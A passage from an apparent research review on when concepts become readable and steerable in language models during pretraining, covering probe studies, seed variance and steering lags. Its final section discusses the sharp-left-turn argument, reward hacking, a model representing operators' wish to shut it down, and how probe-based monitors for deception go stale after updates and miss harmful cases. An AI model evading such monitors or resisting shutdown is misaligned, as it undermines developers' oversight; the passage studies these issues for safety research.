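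The thresholds are also limited evidence about single facts, because each count is an average over all the pairs in a relation, which may include a few very common pairs and many rare ones. Merullo and colleagues write that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the thresholds, so some relations become linear with fewer co-occurrences. They did not retrain a model with altered frequencies, so they do not claim that frequency causes linearity. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42, compared with 0.82 for the factual ones. It is also unclear what to count for a concept like truth or deception, which has no subject and object.

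The study doesn't show that any relation became linear suddenly. A relation could reach the 0.9 threshold gradually, and later checkpoints are up to a trillion tokens apart, so a gradual rise between them could look like a jump. The correlation of 0.82 doesn't settle the question either, because a perfect step and a noisy straight line can give similar correlations. If frequencies were spread evenly and causality jumped from 0 to 1 in the middle of the range, the correlation would be 0.87.

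### Discrete skills and a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that everything a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If usefulness follows a power law, the $k$-th most useful quantum helps on a share of the training examples

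$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose that a model learns a quantum once it has seen $\tau$ examples that use it. After $D$ examples, the last quantum learned is the one that has just reached that count, so $D\,p_n = \tau$, and the number learned is

$$n \propto \left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

To see how this affects an average, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the quanta are concepts. The most common concept occurs once in every million tokens, the second once in every 4 million, the third once in every 9 million, and so on without end. Each forms after exactly 1,000 occurrences, so the $k$-th concept forms after $k^2$ billion tokens.

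| Training tokens | Concepts formed | Share of all occurrences that involve an unformed concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 39% |
| 10 billion | 3 | 17% |
| 100 billion | 10 | 5.8% |
| 1 trillion | 31 | 1.9% |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 0.6% |

Each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the number of concepts by about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, and, after the first few increases, divides the value in the last column by about 3. If each unformed concept adds the same amount of loss whenever it occurs, the loss falls along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, even though every concept in the example is either fully formed or absent.

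The shape of the curve depends on how the concepts are averaged. Loss weights each concept by how often it occurs, whereas a probe study might test the first 100 concepts and weight them equally. In that study, 69 of the 100 would form between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, but this late surge would hardly affect the loss.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task on which real networks behave this way. It has 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network must predict whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. The loss on individual subtasks stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law.

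The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens of ordinary text. For some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but for most it fell over several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta. They also say that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

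Their attempt to find the quanta directly tests the theory only loosely. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how predicting each one would change the smallest model's weights, and many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, which is within the method's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

Other predictions of the quantization model fit less well. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. That paper's alternative, the Domino model, also assumes discrete skills, so the mismatch isn't evidence against discreteness itself. Merullo and colleagues' results also fit poorly. In the quantization model, a larger network has room for more quanta but needs the same number of examples to learn each one, whereas they found that OLMo-7B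 needed only a quarter as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently and that their model leaves this out.

If the truth of each of Wu and Wei's relations becomes readable to probes at its own count, the theory predicts that the relations with the most frequent facts will become readable first. One could check this by comparing the order in which they become readable with their ranking by co-occurrence.

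### One model size, two outcomes

Averages over training runs can hide jumps too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that failed.

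As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while average accuracy rose much more smoothly. Both reflected a gradual increase in the share of successful runs. Anyone who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump, a steady climb or even a decline, depending on the random seeds.

Averaging over runs can hide a sudden jump. Suppose a concept's AUROC is either 0.5 or 0.9 in any one run, and the chance of 0.9 rises from 10% to 30, 50, 70 and 90% over five model sizes. The average AUROC then rises in equal steps from 0.54 to 0.86. At the middle size it is 0.70, a value that no run has. The standard deviation across seeds at that size is 0.20, half the height of the jump, which shows that individual runs are far from the average.

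Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst digit, which is a continuous measure. The two clusters remained, so they aren't a side effect of exact-match scoring.

There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than you would infer from most single runs. Models with one or two layers never learned to add longer numbers. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, although failure was still the most common result. So models can become able to learn a skill at a much smaller size than the one at which they are likely to learn it.

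Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the model further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or above. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the split mainly reflects whether a model had relearned to answer in the required format, and it doesn't show that knowledge of the subjects appears all at once.

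Their grammar experiment shows something closer to a qualitative change. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English and a superficial rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that follows the superficial rule scores 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule and the rest the superficial one, the average would have been about 70% at both sizes and would not have shown the change.

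### Why the timing depends on the seed

In Baherwani and colleagues' work on Pythia, the timing of a sudden gain depended on the seed, which may explain these differences. In their simplest task, the model reads the digits from 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and must continue with 9. All ten runs of the 160M and 410M models eventually learned this, but some runs of the smaller models never did. In the 410M run plotted in *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay on the same experiments, the probability of the right digit jumped from near zero to about 0.6.

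Before the jump, two of the attention heads responsible spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. The task needs both patterns, so learning only one would help little.

Baherwani and colleagues tested how hard such patterns are to find by varying how many input bits determine each output in their 16-bit task. Their one-layer model found the right bits when there were three, out of 560 possible combinations. With eight bits and 12,870 possible combinations, it had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, without the long plateau. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one searches separately.

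This would explain why the same capability arrives early in one run and late in another, and why larger models, which usually have more heads, tend to acquire it sooner. It may also help predict which concept directions could form suddenly. To represent which action goes with which entity, a model must use attention to move information between the right positions in the prompt. But it can tell whether a word names an animal from the word itself, so that direction could form without the model first learning which positions to attend to. Nobody has tested this difference by probing models trained from different random seeds.

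The result is limited to small models and elementary tasks. A model's output can also change suddenly without a sudden change in its activations. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually learned internal features before they suddenly mastered the task.

### Do probe scores vary between seeds?

Researchers have measured this for ordinary linguistic properties, and the results agree well across seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the repeated Pythia runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. They trained linear probes, each on a weighted mixture of all layers, for seven properties: part of speech, grammatical links between words, semantic categories, named entities, which expressions refer to the same thing, sentiment and topic. They plotted the average score over the seeds and the standard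 deviation for each size and checkpoint.

Scores began to improve around step 1,000, rose rapidly until about step 10,000, and then mostly levelled off. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the course of training as highly consistent across seeds. That is hard to reconcile with some runs acquiring a property thousands of steps before others, which would have made the standard deviation midway close to half the total rise. If the runs had all improved suddenly at the same time, the average would have risen suddenly too, but its rise took a tenfold increase in training steps. The remaining possibility is that each property consists of many small onsets. Topic, for instance, covers many words, each of which a model could learn separately.

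They also measured how far a probe's directions turned between neighbouring checkpoints, which directly tests for a change in kind. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed large until step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20 degrees. The directions therefore kept turning throughout the rise in scores, without one sharp turn. However, the angle roughly followed the learning rate, so it may partly reflect the size of the updates.

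Single runs can still be unrepresentative. Two of the ten 410M runs became unstable, with sudden spikes in training loss and drops in performance.

Model outputs vary more between seeds than these probe scores do. On two sets of science questions, different runs of the same model size had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-token probabilities of such runs converge faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. If concept directions behave the same way, seeds should matter most for concepts that the training text rarely requires.

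No one seems to have published a comparable spread for truth, deception, harm or binding. Some studies of such concepts mention several seeds, but these may not be seeds for training the language model. For example, Reblitz-Richardson repeated a test of moral meaning in context with seeds that changed the data split and the probe's starting weights, but used the same language model each time.

Such repeats show how much scores vary when the model stays the same. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes whether a model's answers are correct, found that AUROC had a standard deviation below 0.02 across data splits for ten of 11 models. A larger spread between training runs would therefore probably come from the models themselves. Results were much less stable when the probe was applied to a different data set. For two models, the standard deviation across splits was then about 0.20, as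 large as the spread in the two-cluster example above, even though each model had only one training run.

### What a study needs to report

A study can show that a concept appears suddenly only if it follows that concept alone, in a single run, with checkpoints closer together than the length of the rise. Pythia's early checkpoints are too far apart for this. Many concepts become readable around steps 1,000 to 2,000, but the amount of training doubles between those two steps and no checkpoint was saved in between. At step 10,000, the next checkpoint comes after only 10% more training, so a late jump is better evidence of a sudden onset. Where developers have released everything needed to resume training, researchers could restart from the checkpoint before a rise and save the model every ten steps.

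A claim that a concept appears gradually also needs separate scores for each relation, and ideally for each statement. Otherwise, a mix of relations that appear early and others that appear late could look like one direction forming gradually.

Both claims also need repeated training runs, with the result of each run shown. If half of all runs acquire a concept, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time by chance, but ten runs almost never will. If nine in ten runs acquire it, ten runs will all succeed about 35% of the time, and the study will miss the failures.

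Pythia's ten runs at 410M offer a first test of the binding threshold. If a probe can read the pairings in even one of them, the jump between 410M and 1.0B may reflect a rising chance of success rather than a minimum size. If the probe fails in all ten, a minimum size becomes more plausible, but the public suite has no repeated runs at 1.0B, so we can't tell how reliably models of that size succeed.

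## Does a concept become readable before the model acts on it?

So far, "onset" has meant the point at which a linear probe can read a concept. Two other onsets matter for behaviour. One is when steering starts to work, meaning that adding the concept's direction to a model's activations changes the output as intended. The other is when the model's ordinary answers start to depend on the concept. If readability always came first, and by a known margin, probes could warn of a behaviour before it appeared.

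### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Experiments on small image generators provide early evidence that a model can have an ability before its ordinary output shows it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each labelled with its colour and size. They then asked the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures.

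At first the models drew something close to one of the familiar combinations. A plot of colour accuracy against size accuracy during training headed towards the wrong picture, then turned sharply towards the right one at around step 6,000. From about then, adding a "blue" component inside the model produced small blue circles in all five training runs. Exaggerating the colour in the request worked just as early. Ordinary requests worked only from about step 8,000, and in some runs they never worked.

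The models seem to have lacked only a connection between the request and the ability. When Park and colleagues took the part that processes requests from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints, ordinary requests started to work at about the same point in training as the interventions.

The lag can be much longer. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model failed to produce women with hats on request throughout 2 million training steps, but an intervention could make it do so from around step 500,000. These experiments compare steering with behaviour. They don't show when a concept becomes readable, because the classifiers judged finished pictures rather than activations.

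### When does steering start to work in a language model?

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks Crystal, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, through pretraining. The researchers briefly trained each checkpoint on dialogues so that it could hold a conversation. To find a direction for anger, they paired scenarios that evoke anger with scenarios that evoke another emotion, subtracted one scenario's activations from the other's in each pair, and used PCA to find the direction along which these differences varied most.

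They measured readability as the dot product of that direction with the activation on a new scenario. To test steering, they added the same direction to the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate how angry the replies were. They used a steered reply from the finished chat model as the reference for a score of 10, the top of the scale.

For the first 48% of training, the readability measure for anger looked like noise in every layer. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and steering them had a weaker effect.

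She and colleagues conclude that a model can represent anger well before steering can make it express anger. Their evidence is mostly that prompts could produce angry replies at checkpoints where steering couldn't, but prompting tests behaviour, not linear readability. By their own readability measure, the lag is at most about 20% of training. It could be zero, because the measure first exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers at about the point in training when steering began to work.

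The two also happened close together in training on four sets of reasoning questions. The sharpest rise in the measure between neighbouring layers appeared at 63%, 93%, 99% and 100% of training, and steering began to improve accuracy at 65%, 90%, 99% and 98%, respectively.

Some of this agreement comes from the method, because steering with a PCA direction that is only noise will fail whatever the model represents. A probe trained with labels might have detected anger earlier and supplied a better direction for steering. The PCA direction also rotated suddenly around when steering began to work. This could reflect a change in the representation itself, or it could mean that anger had just overtaken some other difference between the scenarios as the largest source of variation.

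### Steering towards the right answer

The binding experiments make it possible to separate a bad steering target from a model that doesn't respond to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered the Pythia models in their binding test. When a model picked a different action word from the probe, they changed the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h \rVert\, v$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the model's word towards the probe's. The push is therefore half as long as the activation. They counted a wrong answer as repaired if the model then gave the right word.

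Over training, the share of wrong answers that the method repaired rose from 0.019 to 0.668 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.158 to 0.511 in Pythia-6.9B. In the finished 1.4B model, a push of the same length in a wrong direction repaired only 0.077. At step 8,000, the method lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy on all trials from 0.255 to 0.238, because it spoiled more correct answers than it repaired wrong ones. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753.

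The researchers also tried steering towards the known correct word, instead of the word the probe chose, and the results cast doubt on the idea that the model becomes steerable only late in training. The table comes from a separate set of saved results, so its percentages differ slightly from the figures above.

| Model and step | Wrong answers | Repaired with correct word as target | Repaired with probe's word as target | Repaired with random direction |
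|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, the 1.4B model already responded strongly to a push towards the right word, but the probe seldom picked that word. When the probe was right, a push towards its pick was identical to a push towards the right word. The gap of 61 percentage points between the two pushes must therefore come entirely from trials on which the probe was wrong, so it was wrong on at least 61% of all trials.

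By the end of training, steering with the probe's word repaired 64%. This would hardly be possible if the probe were still wrong on 61%, unless steering towards a wrong word often produced the right one by accident. More accurate target words from the probe must therefore explain at least part of the late improvement in the 1.4B model.

Earlier, between steps 1,000 and 8,000, repairs with the correct target rose from 3% to 80%. The model may have become more responsive, or the probe's directions may have been too inaccurate at step 1,000 to steer it. In the 6.9B model, repairs with the correct target kept rising after step 8,000, so targets and responsiveness may have improved together. The researchers also chose different layers at different checkpoints, which may have contributed. They can't separate these causes because they saved totals instead of each trial's target and outcome.

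Successful repairs also don't show that the model had represented the pairing. Suppose one of the action words is "paint". A direction that makes "paint" more likely will repair any question whose answer is "paint", even if the model never connected the word with the entity. The researchers supply that connection when they choose the correct word as the target, so steering can work before the pairing is readable.

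### Readable from the start, but not steerable

The longest reported lag comes from *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which tested six Pythia models from 160M to 12B at eight checkpoints, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Each of the four kinds of task had a known answer, and some added an obstacle, such as distracting cues or a strong prior expectation. Xun measured how well a probe could read the answer, how well the model's output scores identified it, and whether adding the probe's direction made those scores favour the answer more.

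The probe's AUROC on test examples was at least 0.98 at every model size from the first checkpoint (step 1,000) onward. The models' own scores improved much later. In the 12B model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, it pushed the output away from the right answer. It helped only in the 12B model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two detectable effects in 48 tests, so the single improvement is weak evidence that steering works. The four harmful effects are harder to attribute to chance because they all occurred within the first 2,000 steps.

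Xun concludes that a probe can read a concept very accurately and still be useless for changing what the model does. But the near-perfect early scores may not show that the models had learned anything. The tasks contrast answer formats, and the study has no checkpoint from before training to show how much a probe could read from the prompt alone. Xun also reports that readability came first in 11 out of 11 cases, but the paper defines those 11, out of 192, as cases whose milestones came in a standard order.

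The steering result depends on the strength of the push. Xun's standard push has length 1, regardless of the activation's length. If the 5,120 numbers in a Pythia-12B activation had a typical size of 0.5, the activation would have a length of about 36, and a push like Ravulapalli and Chadha's would be 18 times as long as Xun's. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat over a range of strengths, but scaling the push to the activation at each checkpoint would make the comparison fairer. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the largest average effect of a standard push was smaller than the measurement noise.

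Xun also argues that the output depends less and less on the probe's direction. The component of the activations along that direction grew up to 57-fold during training, and at the end of training a standard push in the three largest models had an effect of at most 0.11% of that component. But this percentage would fall as the component grew even if a fixed push kept the same effect, so a fall doesn't show that the output depends less on the direction.

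### How long does behaviour lag?

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* gives an example of information becoming readable before the model acts on it. The researchers showed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of one of them. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, and used a probe to try to identify that sentence from the activation just before the answer.

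After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But the probe was already right 37.2% of the time before any training, because even a random network passes traces of the change on to later tokens. The probe also learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none and had to understand the question. Even the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so the model's apparent lag behind the probe depends on how they tested it.

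Differences in scoring can also exaggerate the lag. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as addition, copying and deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. At the last checkpoint before a model got half its answers right, a probe on its activations usually scored much higher than the model.

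However, the model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe predicted one single-character token at a time. For parity, the answers are "ODD" and "EVEN". If Billa scored the probe on every letter, as the description suggests, a probe that guessed the first letter and got the rest right would average six correct letters out of seven, or 0.86. The probes scored between 0.87 and 0.94.

The gap in addition may have a similar cause. In the smallest model, the probe got 75% of characters right. If errors were independent, about 42% of three-digit answers would be entirely right at that rate, and the model got 43% of its answers right. The gap in copying is harder to explain this way. The probe got 81% of tokens right when the model got no answers right, but if errors were independent, about a third of five-token answers would be correct at that rate.

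In the binding experiments, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear lag. In a second analysis of Pythia-1.4B, the model's accuracy began to rise after an estimated 15% more training than the probe's, but the uncertainty range includes zero lag. The probe's accuracy was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so it could have started rising earlier. The clearer difference is that the probe's accuracy rose faster and ended higher than the model's.

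### Why a readable concept may go unused

Some properties are readable even in untrained networks. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight language models for two properties of geometric constraints. For one property, the probes scored 0.718–0.739 on the trained models and 0.676–0.690 on copies with random weights. For the other, training raised the scores by 0.174–0.220, so at least some of the information the probes used came from training.

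A model may also represent a concept along a direction that its later layers hardly use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output depends only on the first. Both average 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 1/3. The best linear probe weights the less noisy second number nine times as heavily as the first.

A push of length 1 along that probe's direction changes the first number by only 0.11. The difference between the averages points equally along both numbers, so a push of the same length in that direction changes the first by 0.71. This may be why Marks and Tegmark could steer LLaMA-2 much better with differences of averages than with logistic regression. Xun used logistic probes, so some of the null results could have the same cause.

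In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch between what a probe can read in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and what affects the model's answers. They instructed the model to judge factual statements deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

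Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the model's output changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers and mainly affected the probe's score, while removing random features changed 1%. The larger effect of the shared features is to be expected, since the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the output. The small effect of most of the probe's top features is more informative. The changed answers also went overwhelmingly from "True" to "False", so removing the shared features didn't make the model more truthful.

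Tiwari and colleagues start from a truth direction that affects behaviour and show that one can't tell from the probe's weights alone which parts of it matter. They don't claim that the direction as a whole is unused.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of multimodal models, suggests that probes work best where a representation is fully formed, while steering works best in earlier layers, before the output token is determined. The paper's formula for the best steering layer worked for two models, but in a third, MiniCPM, the best layer was later than predicted.

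Finally, a model's output scores can depend on which answer is correct even when the answer it gives does not. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers. The first always scores 0, and the second scores −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always gives the first answer because it scores higher, but the second answer's score shows which one is correct.

In the finished Pythia-1.4B model, the right action word ranked second in 43 of 193 wrong answers, compared with 12 of 232 at step 1,000. A classifier trained on the output scores did about as well on the late errors as one trained on the final activation. That test was small, but it gives no reason to think the model loses the answer when it converts the final activation into output scores.

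### Do probes give early warning?

Probes often detect a concept before the model's answers depend on it, but readability alone is a poor warning that the model will start using it. In Xun's experiments, probes could read the answer from step 1,000 in every model, including the 1B model, whose own scores levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.71. A warning based on readability would have come at the same time for all of them. The reported lags between readability and use also range from nothing measurable to most of a training run, so we couldn't use even a correct warning to predict when the behaviour would appear.

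Readability doesn't always come first. In Ravfogel and colleagues' tests, Pythia-6.9B improved at completing facts correctly before a probe improved at classifying the preceding statements as true or false. Wang and colleagues' Concept Energy, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a concept's directions, usually reached its first peak before readability was rising fastest.

Billa proposes a different warning sign, the effective number of dimensions that a model's activations occupy on a task. For Pythia-2.8B on a set of logical deduction problems, this number fell to a minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The model solved none of the problems until after step 10,000, but it could solve half of them by the end of training. Billa counts this as a warning that came about 49,000 steps in advance.

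But the same fall and recovery happened in Pythia-410M, which never solved more than 28% of the problems and ended at 4%. It also happened early in training on all seven of Billa's other benchmarks. Because the signal appears at nearly the same time for every task and model, we can't use it to predict which abilities will follow.

Measuring part of the mechanism behind a behaviour looks more promising. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks attention heads that attend to the previous token. Models use these heads to continue repeated sequences. The study counts the heads as formed once their score reaches 0.10, and copying as learned once the model's advantage on repeated text reaches 2 nats, meaning it gives the right token about seven times as much probability.

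The heads formed before the models learned to copy in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo 2, the heads had formed by 1 billion tokens, when the model showed no advantage on repeated text, and copying passed its threshold by 21 billion. The measured gap depends on the thresholds for head formation and copying. In the first OLMo, the advantage on repeated text was already 0.71 nats at a checkpoint where the study counted copying as not yet learned.

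This approach needs a known mechanism, which deception and most other abstract concepts lack. For those concepts, a probe result is better treated as a reason to test the model further, by steering it at several strengths and layers and trying more than one kind of prompt. To use probe results as forecasts, researchers would have to follow many concepts through training and record how often the readable ones later affect behaviour, including the cases where they never do.

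## Could a sudden onset catch step-by-step safety work off guard?

Developers mostly make AI systems safe one model at a time. They test a model, fix the faults they find, and use the same tests and methods on the next, larger model. This relies on the next model being similar enough for those tests and methods to still work.

A new model could disrupt that process in three ways. A probe that worked on the last model may fail on the new one. The new model may have a concept that every earlier model lacked, so nobody has had a chance to practise detecting it. Or a concept may appear between two inspections during training, while the developer believes the model still lacks it. All three can happen without a sudden onset, but a sudden onset makes the second and third more likely.

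### Where the worry comes from

The general argument comes from physics, where Philip Anderson wrote in 1972 that a change in quantity can produce an unexpected new kind of behaviour. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) applies this to machine learning. One of its examples is translation from a few samples in the prompt. In the GPT-3 family, scores on a measure called BLEU rose from 5 to 25 between models with 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had trained them specifically to translate. BLEU gives credit for matching runs of up to four words, which may exaggerate the jump.

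Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that attention heads called induction heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. An induction head raises the probability of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues worry that dangerous behaviour could appear just as abruptly, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They add that if behaviour changes discontinuously from one model size to the next, researchers and society will find it harder to prepare.

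Nate Soares makes a more pessimistic argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system becomes highly capable far outside the situations it was trained on and the safety properties its developers trained into it stop working. He argues that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate and useful thinking, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but didn't keep them from inventing condoms to avoid pregnancy.

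Soares imagines a team whose systems let themselves be shut down in games and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment is easy, and then a leap in ability undoes its work. If he is right, good results on earlier models are weak evidence about later ones. He admits that his view is inconvenient to test, because he expects that we already have most of the evidence we will get before the leap. He could change his mind if models passed certain capability thresholds without such a leap, but he can't specify those thresholds in advance.

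Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Soares also lists some replies he has come across, including that natural selection didn't optimise very intelligently, and that humans pulled ahead only because they invented culture, an advantage AI systems couldn't gain over us in the same way. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

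Probe studies can't settle this dispute, because they measure which concepts are readable and the dispute is about what a system aims for. A model could represent "my operators want to shut me down" equally well before and after a left turn, and change only how it responds. A smooth curve for that concept therefore wouldn't weaken Soares's argument, nor would an abrupt one support it, since a concept can become readable without any change in the model's goals.

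### Old probes on new models

Developers already use probes to monitor models, and Wu and Wei describe them as a standard tool for doing so in real time. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers have used probes to detect high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

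A probe, however, is trained on one model's activations. If the next model's activations have a different width, the old probe can't run on it, and the developer has to train a new one. An update that keeps the width, such as further training of the same model, is riskier because the old probe still produces scores, which may no longer be reliable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors for AI agents, treats this staleness as a separate problem from a monitor's initial accuracy or robustness.

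A stale probe can lose much of its value before its AUROC looks bad. Suppose harmful and harmless examples are on average three standard deviations apart along the concept direction, with normally distributed noise of equal size in every direction. The developer sets the cutoff so that 1% of harmless examples trigger an alarm. If further training rotates the concept direction by an angle $\theta$ but the probe stays fixed, the separation along the probe's direction shrinks to $3\cos\theta$ standard deviations.

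| Turn of the concept direction | AUROC of the old probe | Harmful examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% |
| 20° | 0.98 | 69% |
| 40° | 0.95 | 49% |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% |

A turn of 40 degrees lowers AUROC by only 0.03, but the alarm then misses half of the harmful examples instead of a quarter. Turns of this size are plausible. In the repeated Pythia runs, probe directions from neighbouring checkpoints still differed by around 20 degrees late in training, though some of that difference may be noise from fitting the probes. Further training may also shift the scores of harmless examples, which would change the false alarm rate.

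A high AUROC may not show that a monitor is useful, even on the original model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites work in which a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not have been identifying malicious content. It also cites work in which acting on the output of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 made an agent less successful.

Developers can deal with staleness by testing the old probe on every update and retraining it if necessary. A label that describes a fixed text, such as whether a statement is true, should remain valid for any model that reads it, although Wu and Wei say that retraining requires new labels. New labels are harder to avoid for deception, at least when each model writes its own arguments, as in Boxo and colleagues' study.

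Lessons about method can also stop applying as models grow. In Marks and Tegmark's study, for example, combining the two sets of number statements greatly weakened steering in the 13-billion-parameter model but hardly affected it in the 70-billion-parameter one.

### How well can developers forecast the next probe?

Wu and Wei's forecasts are the most direct evidence that a new model's probe error can be predicted. They fitted their size law to at least three of the smallest models in a family, then predicted the probe error of the next size up before measuring it. With a million labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, with error plotted against the logarithm of size, came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases.

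The 72 forecasts cover six concepts, two kinds of probe and three model families, and only two missed by more than 0.05. Two thirds of the forecasts come from Qwen2.5, the family with the most sizes. Forecasts seem to be more accurate when they are based on more model sizes. On Qwen2.5, 7 of the 12 forecasts based on three models were within 0.02, compared with 10 of the 12 based on six.

Wu and Wei also used the laws to choose a probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They predicted from the five smaller models that the ordinary linear probe would do better on truth with fewer than 9,300 labels and the more elaborate CC++ probe with more. The measured curves crossed at 9,100 labels. A developer could use this kind of forecast to decide how many examples to label before the new model is ready.

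A forecast of a probe's error that is off by 0.02 can still matter if the probe is used as an alarm. The CC++ probe for truth had an error of 0.056 on the largest Qwen2.5 model. If its scores were normally distributed, a cutoff with 1% false alarms would catch 47% of false statements. With an error of 0.076, it would catch 38% at the same false alarm rate. For general harm, the fitted error at 72 billion parameters is only about 0.009, so a forecast could be three times too high and still be within 0.02.

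Each forecast also covers only the next model size, which is between two and three times as large. The models are base models, but developers usually deploy a model after further training, which can change how readable a concept is. And because Wu and Wei trained a new probe on each model, a developer can't use their forecasts to judge whether an old probe still works.

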